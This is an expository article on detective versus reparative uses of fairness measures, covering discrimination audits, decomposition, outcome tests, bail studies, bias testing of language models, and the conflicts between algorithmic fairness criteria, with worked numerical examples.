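# Detective and reparative fairness measures: when a finding of discrimination calls for correction and when a social disparity can justify a programme

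## Discrimination, disparity and two uses of a fairness measure

A fairness measure is a number that compares how groups fare under some process, such as hiring, lending, university admission or a computer program's scoring of defendants. Employers, regulators and computer scientists use detective measures to find out whether particular decisions treat people worse because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. They use reparative measures to record that groups fare unequally and to set a target for narrowing the gap, whoever caused it. These labels are descriptive, and the research literature has no fixed terms for the two. Proof that a firm turned people away because of their race is a reason for that firm to put things right. But when a record shows only that few members of a group hold good jobs, people have long disputed whether anyone is obliged to act, and who.

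### One firm, two sets of hires

Two groups, A and B, of 100 people each apply for the same job driving a heavy lorry. The firm hires only people with a licence, and 60 people in group A and 30 in group B have one. In Case 1, the firm hires half the licence holders in each group, 30 from A and 15 from B. In Case 2, it again hires 30 from A but only 10 from B.

| | Group A | Group B | B's rate divided by A's |
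|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: hired, of all applicants | 30% | 15% | 0.50 |
| Case 1: hired, of licence holders | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Case 2: hired, of all applicants | 30% | 10% | 0.33 |
| Case 2: hired, of licence holders | 50% | 33% | 0.67 |

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get the job, and the last column gives the ratio of the two groups' rates. In Case 1, applicants from B are half as likely to get the job as applicants from A, but licence holders in both groups have a 50% chance.

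The disparity in Case 2 has two sources. If B had done as well as A, the firm would have hired 30 of its members, so 20 hires are missing. If the firm had hired B's licence holders at the same rate as A's, it would have hired 15. Five of the missing hires therefore result from the firm's decisions. The other 15 are missing because B has 30 fewer licence holders than A, and at A's rate the firm would have hired half of those 30.

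This split depends on the order of the steps. If we first give B as many licence holders as A, 60, and the firm still hires one in three of them, it hires 20 people from B, ten more than it did. Treating those 60 as it treats A's licence holders would then add another ten, so the split becomes 10 and 10. The 5-and-15 split suits a question about what this firm did, because it counts B's actual licence holders, the people who could complain to the firm. It also assumes that the firm could have created five more posts. With only 40 posts to fill, equal treatment of licence holders would have meant about 27 hires from A and 13 from B.

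Economists have run experiments with the same structure. In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) asked hiring managers to rate three sets of résumés. The first set had distinctively white names and the work experience that white applicants typically obtain. The second had distinctively Black names and the same experience. The third had distinctively Black names and the more limited experience that Black applicants would have after the discrimination in entry-level hiring that an earlier study had documented. Managers rated the third set about a fifth of a standard deviation below the first. The names alone made a small and statistically insignificant difference, so nearly all of the gap came from the experience. The researchers knew why the experience differed because they had built the difference into the résumés, whereas the licence figures contain no information about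 what caused the differences they record.

### Four questions about a gap

Both cases have a gap between groups, and the numbers of applicants and hires in each group are enough to show it. A disparity is any difference in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause, though some researchers use the word more narrowly. *The Target Study* (2022), a framework for measuring disparities, discusses models that split a raw difference into an unjust portion, which counts as disparity or discrimination, and a remainder that does not. Under that narrower usage, calling the 15-point gap in Case 1 a disparity requires first judging it unjust.

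To judge whether this decision-maker caused the disparity, the investigator needs a conditioning variable, a factor held constant when comparing groups. In the example, this is the licence. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) distinguishes absolute measures, which compare whole groups and assume that everyone in them is alike, from conditional measures, which capture only the part of the difference that people's other characteristics cannot explain. In Case 1, the absolute ratio is 0.5 and the conditional ratio is 1.

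*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) analysed a real counterpart to Case 1, graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) gives figures for the six largest departments, which together admitted 45% of the men who applied and 30% of the women. Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the six departments and at a slightly lower rate in the other two. About half of the men, but only 7% of the women, applied to the two departments that admitted most of their applicants.

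The answer for Case 2 is less certain than the arithmetic suggests, because a shortfall of five among 30 licence holders could come from prejudice, chance, or a difference the table leaves out, such as years on the road.

Comparing only people who meet a requirement makes sense if the job needs that requirement. Driving a heavy lorry does require a licence. If the job were in the warehouse instead, the firm would still be treating licence holders alike, and the conditional ratio in Case 1 would still be 1, but the comparison would leave out people without a licence who could do the work just as well. Bohren and colleagues illustrate this with an American lawsuit, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a high school diploma for transfers between jobs. Black and white employees with the same schooling had the same chance of a transfer, so a study that held schooling constant would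 have found no discrimination. The Supreme Court ruled against the company, noting that the diploma had no bearing on whether a person could do the jobs. As Bohren and colleagues put it, a researcher has to take an explicit stance on who counts as equally qualified, and that choice determines what the study can find.

Even a full account of the firm's conduct would not show whether the inequality behind the gap is unjust, because it would not explain why fewer people from B hold lorry licences. Driving schools may have turned them away, or fewer of them may have wanted to drive lorries. Earlier discrimination can also compound. In the journal version of their paper, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025) report a field experiment in which employers discriminated more against inexperienced workers, which kept those workers from gaining the experience that later employers rewarded.

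The verdict depends both on facts of this sort and on one's view of what injustice is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* describes the dispute over the latter. The political theorist Iris Marion Young held that structural injustice can arise when many people and institutions pursue their own goals, mostly within accepted rules. Some critics reply that calling something an injustice expresses a grievance, and that a grievance makes sense only against a culpable agent. Others think individuals can be liable for such outcomes without being culpable.

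### Direct and indirect discrimination

Discrimination takes two forms, which correspond to the questions of whether the firm treated people differently and whether it needed its rule. Direct discrimination, or disparate treatment in American usage, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. A manager in Case 2 who passed over licensed drivers because they belonged to B would be discriminating directly. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. A licence rule for warehouse staff would be an example.

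The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination by how the disadvantage comes about, not by whether it is intended. Discrimination is direct when the disadvantage results from the decision-maker's idea of the victim as a member of the group, and indirect when it results from a rule that bears harder on the group, whatever the decision-maker had in mind. Direct discrimination can therefore be unintentional, as when a manager with an unconscious bias treats women worse because they are women while sincerely disavowing any such motive. Indirect discrimination can be intentional, as when an employer who wants to be rid of women dismisses everyone under 5 feet 10 inches, knowing whom the rule will catch.

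### One number, two uses

An investigator who uses a measure detectively wants to isolate the firm's own contribution to a disparity, and so compares licence holders across groups. The figures show how the rule affects each group, but a finding of indirect discrimination also depends on whether the firm needs the rule, which the investigator must judge from evidence about the job.

Someone who uses a measure reparatively starts with how large a gap is and whether it is shrinking. Few people would set a target for closing a gap they thought harmless, so this use also depends on a view about justice, or at least about what would be better, that the measurement cannot provide.

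The selection-rate ratio can serve either purpose. A regulator who sees the ratio of 0.5 in Case 1 may investigate the firm, then end the investigation after finding the licence rule and the equal treatment of licence holders. A trade association may decide to raise the same ratio to 0.8 by paying for driving lessons. If 48 people in B held licences, the firm would hire 24 of them under its existing practice, and the association would meet its target without any finding of discrimination.

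*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), a computer science paper, uses the ratio in both ways. It first tests the ratio against the American rule of thumb that one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's, and all three data sets in its experiments fail. It then makes the ratio the goal of a repair procedure, which alters the data until classifiers trained on them pass. Predictions became less useful as the ratio rose towards 1, the value computer scientists call demographic parity.

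Britain's National Health Service publishes such ratios every year. According to NHS England's *Workforce Race Equality Standard* (2026), the data are meant to let organisations compare themselves with others and to encourage them to improve, which is a reparative aim. The Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS Foundation Trust, one of the bodies covered, reports in its *Workforce race equality standard (WRES) 2025* that white applicants on a shortlist were 2.57 times as likely to be appointed as Black, Asian or minority ethnic ones. That is a selection-rate ratio of about 0.39, and the trust publishes it beside its action plans. Because these applicants had all reached the shortlist, the figure is also relevant to the detective question of what happened in the interviews. The ratio alone is not enough to settle that question, since people on a shortlist still differ in experience and skill.

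Moving a number from one use to the other is risky because a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target, which is known as Goodhart's law. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) argues that fairness measures are especially prone to this. For example, if the firm in Case 1 persuaded 50 of the 70 unlicensed people in B not to apply, its 15 hires from B would come from 50 applicants. The selection rate would be 30% and the ratio would be 1, even though the firm would have hired no more people from B.

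### Making good a wrong and sharing goods

The two uses draw on two ideas of justice. Corrective justice requires people to repair the wrongs they have done. Distributive justice concerns how to share goods among people who all have some claim on them, for instance by need, desert or equality.

The encyclopedia's entry on justice uses the example of a stolen computer to distinguish corrective from distributive justice. If Bill steals Alice's computer, he must return or replace it, even if Alice is richer than she deserves to be. The duty falls on Bill in particular, so corrective justice does not allow anyone to take one of Charles's computers instead, even if Charles is richer still and just as undeservedly. If Alice loses her computer in a boating accident, she may have a distributive claim under an insurance scheme, but she has no corrective claim, because nobody wronged her.

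If the firm in Case 2 wrongly rejected five licensed drivers, it is in the same position as Bill. The 15 hires that trace back to licences are harder to classify. They may resemble the boating accident or a theft by somebody other than the firm.

A correction removes a fault found in a decision process or compensates those it harmed. A programme is a forward-looking measure, such as outreach, training, targets or preferences, to reduce a disparity between groups. Programmes designed to improve the position of a disadvantaged group are called positive action in Europe and affirmative action in the United States. One law may provide for both corrections and programmes. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000) bans racial discrimination in employment, education and other fields. It requires sanctions for breaches, and these may include compensation to the victim.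 A separate article allows member states to adopt measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to racial or ethnic origin, regardless of who caused them.

The pandemic prevented school-leaving exams in England in 2020, so the exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to predict grades. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell describe in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* how the algorithm tied pupils' grades to their schools' past results, so that strong pupils at weak schools received lower grades than they deserved. Black, Asian and minority ethnic pupils were disproportionately among them. After a public outcry, the authorities raised marks in line with teachers' predictions. This corrected the grades but did not address why some schools had done worse for years, which would have required a programme.

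### Earlier distinctions

Legal scholars have long distinguished formal equality, which means treating like cases alike, from substantive equality, which takes account of people's different starting positions and the history that produced them. Case 1 satisfies formal equality as long as the licence is a fair requirement, but a supporter of substantive equality would ask why B holds half as many licences. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) applies this distinction to the study of algorithms and argues for moving from formal to substantive equality.

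The pair overlaps with detective and reparative uses but doesn't match them exactly. Wachter and colleagues treat the ban on indirect discrimination as a tool of substantive equality, although finding such discrimination is a detective use. They also distinguish substantive equality of opportunity from positive action. Substantive equality of opportunity changes the selection criteria to allow for past inequality, for example by relying less on recommendation letters. Positive action can adjust the result and leave the procedure unchanged, as when Northern Ireland sought equal numbers of Catholic and Protestant police officers.

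A distinction from the philosophy of machine learning is closer to the present one. In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher observes that researchers use statistical criteria, such as equal error rates across groups or scores that carry the same meaning for each group, both to evaluate systems for bias and to reduce it. Those who evaluate a system this way assume that any fair system would satisfy the criterion, whereas those who build the criterion into a system's training assume that satisfying it is enough to make the system fair. Fleisher accepts neither assumption and holds that a criterion can at most provide evidence of fairness, and that whether it does depends on the case. Reducing bias in this sense is also narrower than reparative use, because it changes only the system. Retraining a hiring program, for example, will not give anyone in B a licence.

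Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, distinguishes procedural fairness from distributive justice. Procedural fairness concerns whether a scoring method gives sound reasons for treating people differently, while distributive justice concerns the resulting burdens on individuals and across society. On this view, a procedurally fair method can still produce unjust outcomes, so a firm could have nothing to correct in how it picks among licence holders even though the distribution of jobs remained open to objection.

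## Testing whether decisions discriminate

Investigators cannot tell from the hiring figures in Case 2 why the lorry firm hired a smaller share of B's licence holders than of A's. They have four main ways to find out. They can send in applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent group, use the firm's records to compare applicants with similar qualifications, check how well the people it hired did the job, or study organisations that assign cases to decision-makers roughly at random.

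### Audits that change only the name

In a correspondence audit, researchers send employers fictitious applications, randomly assign them names that suggest different groups, and count the replies. Because the names are assigned at random, a gap in replies too large to be chance must be a response to the names. The Becker Friedman Institute's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024) describes the best-known early example, in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively white names such as Emily and Greg received 50% more callbacks than equivalent résumés with distinctively Black names such as Lakisha and Jamal.

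An audit that samples newspaper advertisements measures discrimination across a labour market but reveals little about any one employer. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters tested 108 large firms individually, applying to up to 125 entry-level vacancies at each, every vacancy in a different county. They sent most vacancies four pairs of applications, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name in each pair. A name counted as distinctive if more than 90% of people with that name were of one race. The researchers assigned schooling and work history at random, then recorded whether the employer phoned, emailed or texted within 30 days.

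They sent 83,643 applications in all. Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the Black rate. This gap is smaller than in most earlier audits, perhaps because very large employers discriminate less. It varied widely across firms, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, nearly as large as the average gap. The fifth of firms with the largest gaps accounted for almost half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

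An audit that pooled all the firms would have found no discrimination by sex, because male and female applicants were equally likely to hear back overall. But some companies favoured men and others favoured women, and the standard deviation of the gap across firms was 2.7 points, larger than for race.

A name can suggest more than race, so an employer might reject Lakisha because, for example, her name suggests a poor family. Kline and colleagues compared employers' responses to different names within the same race and sex and found no significant differences, which makes it more likely that employers were reacting to race. These audits also record only the employer's first reply, so they miss bias in interviews and pay offers, and they cover only applicants with qualifications like those the researchers invented.

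Audits cannot show that an employer's requirements are unjustified, as Duke Power's diploma rule was. This is their most important limitation, and it arises because they are designed so that qualifications do not depend on the applicant's name.

### The same test on software

An auditor can run the same application through a computer program repeatedly, changing only the name. A change in the decision is called a counterfactual flip, and the flip rate is the share of comparisons that produce one. A flip is good evidence of discrimination if the program always gives the same answer to the same input. Language models often don't, so a flip from one may be due to chance.

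*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much random variation between runs can affect a test for bias. Suppose a model rejects an applicant 10% of the time, whatever the name. Two runs will then disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), so a flip rate of 18% is no evidence of bias. If the auditor tries six names, the chance that the six decisions are not all the same rises to 47% (1 − 0.9⁶ − 0.1⁶). An auditor who compared the 47% from six names with the 18% from two repeat runs would report a large disparity where none existed.

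Scores have the same problem. For normally distributed noise, the distance between the highest and lowest of six scores is on average 2.25 times the distance between two. Morla and colleagues overlooked this in an earlier draft and took a ratio of about 2.4 for substantial disparity. They now compare the spread across six names with the spread across six repeat runs of the same application, which serves as the noise floor. They also shuffle the names' group labels within each profile 10,000 times and count how often the shuffled groups end up as far apart as the real ones. This second test can detect a difference that always runs in the same direction, even if it is too small to widen the overall spread.

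They applied both tests to four language models: Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, all from one company, and the openly available Llama 3.1 8B. The models made decisions about invented job applicants, borrowers and patients whose names suggested a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Of 34 combinations of model, task and prompt, two had spreads above the noise floor, but no group was consistently ahead in either. Another four, all in hiring, showed a consistent order among the groups. In those four, the gaps were 1.4 to 2.7 points on a 100-point scale, and applicants whose names suggested white men scored lowest.

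In one of those four, Sonnet advanced 50% of the applicants with white male names and 64.6% of those with Black female names, a selection-rate ratio of 0.77. But the hiring tests used only 24 profiles and five names for each group. Two other combinations narrowly missed significance, and white men ranked lowest in one and Black men in the other. The study is better evidence of how to set a noise floor than of which group these models favour.

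A flip rate describes a whole system, but an employer may want to know which rejections to review. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes a test for single decisions. The auditor replaces the applicant's race, sex and age, and any listed features that stand in for them, with the values of the favoured group, and then scores the application again. If the pass mark is 70 and the score rises from 68 to 73, the decision has flipped. A rise from 40 to 52 is larger but does not count as a flip, because the program would have rejected the applicant either way.

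On American census data, which stood in for job applications, reviewing the 5% of decisions that this method ranked highest would have found 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% if people had been chosen for review by group membership. But Barach defines a harmed applicant as one whose rejection flips under this same test, so the figures measure how efficiently the method finds flips, not how many unfair decisions it misses. The method also cannot detect a proxy that nobody has listed. For example, a program that marked down graduates of women's colleges would pass if the auditor had classified "college" as a measure of merit.

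### Adjusting the records

Records of real decisions let investigators look beyond the first reply. In a regression, the investigator fits an equation that predicts pay or selection from people's qualifications and adds a term for their group. The size of that term is the gap between members of different groups who have the same recorded qualifications. A decomposition uses such equations to divide the average gap between groups into a part explained by differences in qualifications and an unexplained part. For example, a firm might have the following payroll.

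| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Average experience | 6 years | 3 years |
| Hourly pay with no experience | £12 | £11 |
| Extra hourly pay per year of experience | £1 | £1 |
| Average hourly pay | £18 | £14 |

Women earn £4 an hour less than men on average. They have three fewer years of experience, and the firm pays £1 an hour more for each year, so experience explains £3 of the gap. The other £1 is the unexplained gap between men and women with equal experience. If the firm paid more for a year of men's experience than for a year of women's, the split between explained and unexplained would depend on whose rate the investigator used, as it depended on the order of the steps in the licence example.

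It could be wrong to call the £1 discrimination or the £3 innocent. Suppose half of the men and none of the women work nights, and the firm pays everyone on the night shift £2 extra. The premium adds £1 to men's average pay. Once the investigator includes night work in the equation, no unexplained gap remains. An investigator who omitted it would have wrongly accused the firm of paying women less for the same work. Economists call this error omitted variable bias.

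The opposite error is to hold constant something that is a product of discrimination. If the firm refused to hire women until six years ago, that policy caused their shorter experience, and so also the £3 that experience explains. An investigator who controls for experience removes that part of the discrimination from the result. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, call this included variable bias, and others call such a variable a tainted control.

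The two biases have the same mathematical form. In the simplest case, each equals the factor's effect on the decision multiplied by the difference in how common the factor is between the groups. Night work adds £2 to pay and is 50 percentage points more common among men, so leaving it out shifts the estimate by £1. A factor that is equally common in both groups causes no bias, whether or not the investigator includes it.

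Night work could also reflect discrimination, if managers had kept women off the night shift. The payroll would look the same in that case, so the investigator needs evidence about how people came to work nights to tell whether the mistake would be to hold night work constant or to leave it out. What to hold constant also depends on the question. Someone who asks whether today's pay scale treats equally experienced workers alike should hold experience constant. To find out what the firm owes women for its whole conduct, an investigator would need to count the years in which it shut them out.

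### The earnings gap at Uber

In *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy*, Cook, Diamond and colleagues (2021) studied unusually complete records on more than a million Uber drivers in the United States. Women earned about 7% less than men per hour of work. Uber's program for assigning trips ignores a driver's sex, and the researchers, some of whom worked or had worked for Uber, found that neither the program nor passengers' cancellations contributed to the gap.

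Three factors accounted for the entire pay gap. Men had more experience on the platform, because they drove more hours each week and were less likely to quit, and experienced drivers earn more. Men and women also drove in different places, largely because they lived in different places, and women's areas were safer but less lucrative. Finally, men drove faster and so completed more trips. In a 2018 version of the paper, the researchers concluded that a pay gap can persist in a flexible labour market without gender discrimination, because women's time away from paid work is more valuable to them and because men and women have different preferences and constraints.

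*A broader view of discrimination*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, accepts the study's figures but rejects its interpretation, mainly because of how it treats experience. The gap in hourly earnings is only 7%, but men's and women's participation rates differ by a factor of 2.7, and the researchers did not ask whether women leave because passengers harass them. If harassment does drive women away, the largest effect of passengers' discrimination would be on who stays, and a study that looks for discrimination only in cancelled trips would miss it.

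The chapter raises similar doubts about the other two factors. Women may avoid lucrative districts because those districts are more dangerous for them. Passengers may give lower ratings to women who drive as fast as men, if they find the same behaviour aggressive in a woman. Speed also raises the risk of accidents, so an assignment program that doesn't account for safety arguably rewards men for worse service.

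These are hypotheses, since the chapter offers no measurements of harassment or of how passengers rate fast women drivers. It therefore does not show that discrimination caused the gap, but it does establish that the decomposition cannot rule this out. The regressions show that experience, location and speed account for the 7%, but concluding that there is "no gender discrimination" also requires judging all three to be legitimate. Drivers can benefit from the findings before anyone settles that dispute. *A broader view of discrimination* suggests making harassment easier to report, warning drivers who speed, and teaching newcomers the strategies that experienced drivers have learned.

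### Checking how the selected turned out

Because nobody can list every legitimate factor, some researchers look at results instead. An outcome test assumes that a decision-maker who demands more of one group will select better performers from it. If a bank lends to members of group B only when they are exceptionally safe, its borrowers from group B should repay more often than its borrowers from group A. The investigator therefore needs to know only who received loans and who repaid, not how the bank judged them.

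But the average borrower may be far from the bank's cut-off. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, and the bank can see how likely each one is to repay.

| Chance of repaying | Applicants from A | Applicants from B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70 | 20 |
| 85% | 20 | 50 |
| 75% | 10 | 30 |

A bank that lends to everyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying applies the same standard to groups A and B. It makes 90 loans in A, of which 92.8% are repaid on average, and 70 in B, of which 87.9% are repaid on average. These averages differ because far more of A's applicants are very likely to repay, but an investigator who compared them would wrongly conclude that the bank was holding A to a higher standard.

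If the bank now lowers its cut-off to 70% for A alone, it lends to all ten of A's applicants with a 75% chance of repaying and refuses all 30 of B's. This is plain discrimination against B, but A's borrowers repay 91% of the time and B's still repay 87.9%, so the test still wrongly indicates discrimination against A. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality, because the averages include many people who were never close to the margin between approval and refusal.

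Comparing only the borderline borrowers solves the problem in this example. The fair bank's riskiest borrowers have an 85% chance of repaying in both groups, whereas the biased bank accepts a 75% chance from group A and requires 85% from group B. In practice, an investigator rarely knows who was borderline and has to infer it, for example from cases that a strict decision-maker would refuse and a lenient one would approve.

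Even a perfect comparison at the margin misses what economists call statistical discrimination. Suppose the bank has only rough information about each person and, knowing that B's members repay less often on average, lowers its rating of all of them accordingly. If it judges the averages correctly, borderline borrowers from the two groups will repay equally often and the bank will pass the test. But a reliable applicant from B is more likely to be refused than an equally reliable applicant from A. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in a working-paper version of their bail study, therefore conclude that outcome tests cannot rule out every violation of American anti-discrimination law.

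### Cases assigned at random

Researchers cannot send fictitious defendants to a bail hearing, and a judge's records omit much of what the judge saw. In New York City, however, a rotating calendar largely determines which judge hears a case, so judges in the same court and shift see a similar mix of defendants. Arnold and colleagues used this rotation to estimate how judges treat white and Black defendants who pose the same risk.

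The law requires bail judges to release most people before trial while limiting the risk of misconduct, which the researchers define as missing a court date or being arrested again. The researchers therefore want to compare defendants with the same potential for misconduct, but they can observe misconduct only among people a judge released. A hypothetical judge who sees 100 defendants of each race illustrates their solution.

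| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit no misconduct if released | 80 | 60 |
| Number of these released | 72 (90%) | 48 (80%) |
| Would commit misconduct if released | 20 | 40 |
| Number of these released | 10 (50%) | 16 (40%) |
| All released | 82 | 64 |

The court's records show that the judge released 82 of 100 white defendants, 10 of whom went on to commit misconduct, and 64 of 100 Black defendants, 16 of whom did. If researchers also know that 20% of all the white defendants and 40% of all the Black defendants would commit misconduct if released, they can compare release rates at equal risk. Among defendants who would not commit misconduct, the judge released 72 of 80 white defendants (90%) and 48 of 60 Black defendants (80%). Among those who would, the judge released 10 of 20 white defendants (50%) and 16 of 40 Black defendants (40%). At equal risk, white defendants are therefore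 10 points more likely to be released. The other 8 points of the 18-point gap in release rates reflect the difference in risk.

No judge releases everybody, so the researchers cannot observe the overall risk directly. For each race, they look at how misconduct among released defendants changes from stricter judges to more lenient ones, and extend the trend to a release rate of 100%.

Their data covered 595,186 cases and 268 judges between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. After adjusting for the court and the time of the hearing, the gap was 6.8 percentage points. By the researchers' most conservative estimate, 4.2 of those points, or 62%, reflected a difference in release rates between white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The 2020 version of the paper called this portion racial discrimination. The 2022 version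 calls it disparate impact, a term it uses for the effects of both direct bias and neutral-looking rules.

The bail figures also show both errors of control. The 6.8-point gap overstates unequal treatment because it leaves out risk. Controlling for criminal history, type of charge and other recorded facts reduces the gap to 5.2 points, which is still too large because those facts capture risk imperfectly. When the researchers added the same controls to a comparison that already held risk constant, the gap fell from 4.2 to about 3.5 points. The controls removed some of the unequal treatment from the measured gap, because judges were weighing facts such as a criminal record in ways that disadvantaged Black defendants who were no riskier.

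At equal risk, judges were less likely to release Black defendants than white defendants. An ordinary outcome test would have wrongly suggested that judges were too lenient towards Black defendants, because released Black defendants were 6.6 percentage points more likely than released white defendants to miss court or be arrested again.

The method's estimates of risk will be wrong if the trend in misconduct bends sharply beyond the most lenient judges, although Arnold and colleagues obtained similar results with several ways of extending the trend. They also had to decide what judges may legitimately consider. Judges in New York are supposed to consider only whether a defendant will return to court, but the main analysis also counts new arrests. The researchers repeated the analysis with the narrower definition and reached the same main finding. The method also relies on cases being assigned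 at random, and many decision-makers, such as a manager who always recruits for the same department, do not receive cases that way.

Some researchers compare decision-makers with one another instead of comparing groups. Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, studied American immigration judges, whose very different rates of granting asylum had led earlier researchers to describe the system as a lottery. Because those judges hear different kinds of cases, Auerbach and Sobel compared each judge with colleagues who could have received the same cases, and found only limited differences. This method can identify a judge who differs from colleagues, but it cannot detect a bias against one nationality that all the judges share equally. The bail study can detect a shared bias because it compares how each judge treats white and Black defendants.

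### Positive and null findings

A gap found by a well-designed audit is a fault, because it means some employers treated applicants differently based on their names. The audit also measures the size of the fault and, with enough data, shows where it lies. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants, though about one in 20 of the firms their method identifies should be included wrongly. Those companies accounted for nearly 40% of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and they discriminated in at least a fifth of the jobs they advertised. The bail researchers estimated that at least 87% of judges treated equally risky white and Black defendants differently.

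Neither study shows which rule or habit was responsible. Kline and colleagues found smaller racial gaps at firms that called applicants from a few central telephone numbers. This suggests that central control of recruitment may help, but the researchers did not assign firms to recruit that way. They also think it unclear whether an audit alone would be enough to win a lawsuit, and see its main value in helping regulators decide where to investigate. Because the applicants in an audit are fictitious, a regulator would still have to find the real applicants whom the firm turned away before anyone could be compensated.

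Null findings are harder to interpret, partly because the sample may have been too small to detect discrimination. The spread in the sex gap across firms implies that some of the 108 companies discriminate against women, but the researchers could not confidently identify any of them. They sent each firm at most about 500 applications of each sex, and at a contact rate near 24%, chance alone can easily move a firm's gap by two or three percentage points. Morla and colleagues addressed this problem by adding a large bias to their data and confirming that their tools detected it. A null result from those tools is therefore some evidence against a large bias, but not against a small one.

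A larger sample does not fix a test that holds the wrong thing constant. If Arnold and colleagues had found no gap, they would have shown only that judges released equally risky Black and white defendants at equal rates. Their measure of risk includes new arrests. If the police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, a Black defendant is more likely to be rearrested than a white defendant who behaves the same way, and the comparison would treat that difference in policing as a difference in risk.

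## Fairness criteria for algorithms

Banks, courts and employers use programs that score people, for example on how likely they are to repay a loan or commit another offence. Computer scientists test these programs with fairness criteria, which are statistical conditions that compare scores, decisions and outcomes across groups. Most criteria belong to one of three families: calibration by group, error-rate parity and demographic parity. They conflict when base rates differ between groups, so anyone who tests or builds a program has to decide which differences matter.

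### The formulas

In the formulas below, Y = 1 means that a person has the property the program is used to predict, such as repaying a loan, and Y = 0 means that the person lacks it. S is the program's score. D = 1 means that the program predicts the property, usually because the score is above a cut-off, and D = 0 means that it does not. The vertical bar means "given", so P(Y = 1 | S = 7, A) is the probability that someone in group A with a score of 7 has the property.

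A score is calibrated by group if people with the same score have the property equally often, whatever their group. For every score s:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, B)

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, explain why it matters to the person using a score that it means the same probability in every group. If a score of 7 meant a 70% chance of repayment in group A but 60% in group B, a lender would have an incentive to treat two applicants with that score differently depending on their group.

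Error-rate parity compares people who turn out the same way. The false positive rate is the share of people without the property whom the program wrongly predicts to have it. The false negative rate is the share of people with the property whom the program misses. Error-rate parity requires one or both of these rates to be equal across groups:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, B)

P(D = 0 | Y = 1, A) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, B)

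Computer scientists call the combination of the two "equalized odds". In lending, it means that reliable borrowers have the same chance of a loan in either group, and unreliable borrowers also have the same chance in either group.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity or independence, requires only that the program make positive predictions at the same rate in each group:

P(D = 1 | A) = P(D = 1 | B)

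An auditor can check demographic parity without knowing people's actual outcomes. The other criteria require that information, but a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Wachter and colleagues point out that verifying error-rate parity for a program in use would often require giving loans to some applicants at random.

### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for a loan, and that 60 in A and 30 in B would repay it. A perfect predictor approves exactly those 90 people. It makes no errors, so both error rates are zero in both groups. It is also calibrated, because everyone it scores as a repayer repays and nobody else would. But it approves 60% of A and 30% of B, so it fails demographic parity. To pass, the bank would have to refuse people who would repay, lend to people who would not, or both.

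Real programs make mistakes. Suppose a program has a true positive rate of 80% in both groups, meaning that it approves 80% of the people who would repay. Suppose its positive predictive value is also 80% in both groups, meaning that 80% of the people it approves do repay. Having equal positive predictive values across groups is called predictive parity. It resembles calibration but pools everyone above the cut-off, so a calibrated score can fail it if one group's approved applicants have higher average scores than the other's.

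| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Number of these approved | 48 (80%) | 24 (80%) |
| Would not repay | 40 | 70 |
| Number of these approved | 12 (30%) | 6 (8.6%) |
| All approved | 60 | 30 |
| Share of approved who repay | 80% | 80% |

In group A, the program approves 48 of the 60 people who would repay. Those 48 make up 80% of its approvals, so it approves 60 people in all, 12 of whom will default. Those 12 are among the 40 people in A who would not repay, so the false positive rate is 30%. In group B, the same calculation gives 24 good loans and 6 bad ones. But 70 people in B would not repay, so the false positive rate is 6 in 70, or about 8.6%.

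Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relationship. If p is the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, then:

FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × TPR

When two groups have the same PPV and TPR, p is the only term on the right that can differ, so unequal base rates produce unequal false positive rates. The bank could equalise the false positive rates by approving another 15 people in B who would not repay. It would then make 45 loans in B, and borrowers would repay 24 of them, or 53%, compared with 80% in A.

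Demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds. If the groups have the same true and false positive rates, the gap in approval rates equals the difference in base rates multiplied by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. With a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 30%, the 30-point difference in base rates produces a 15-point gap in approvals. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or the program approves unreliable borrowers as often as reliable ones.

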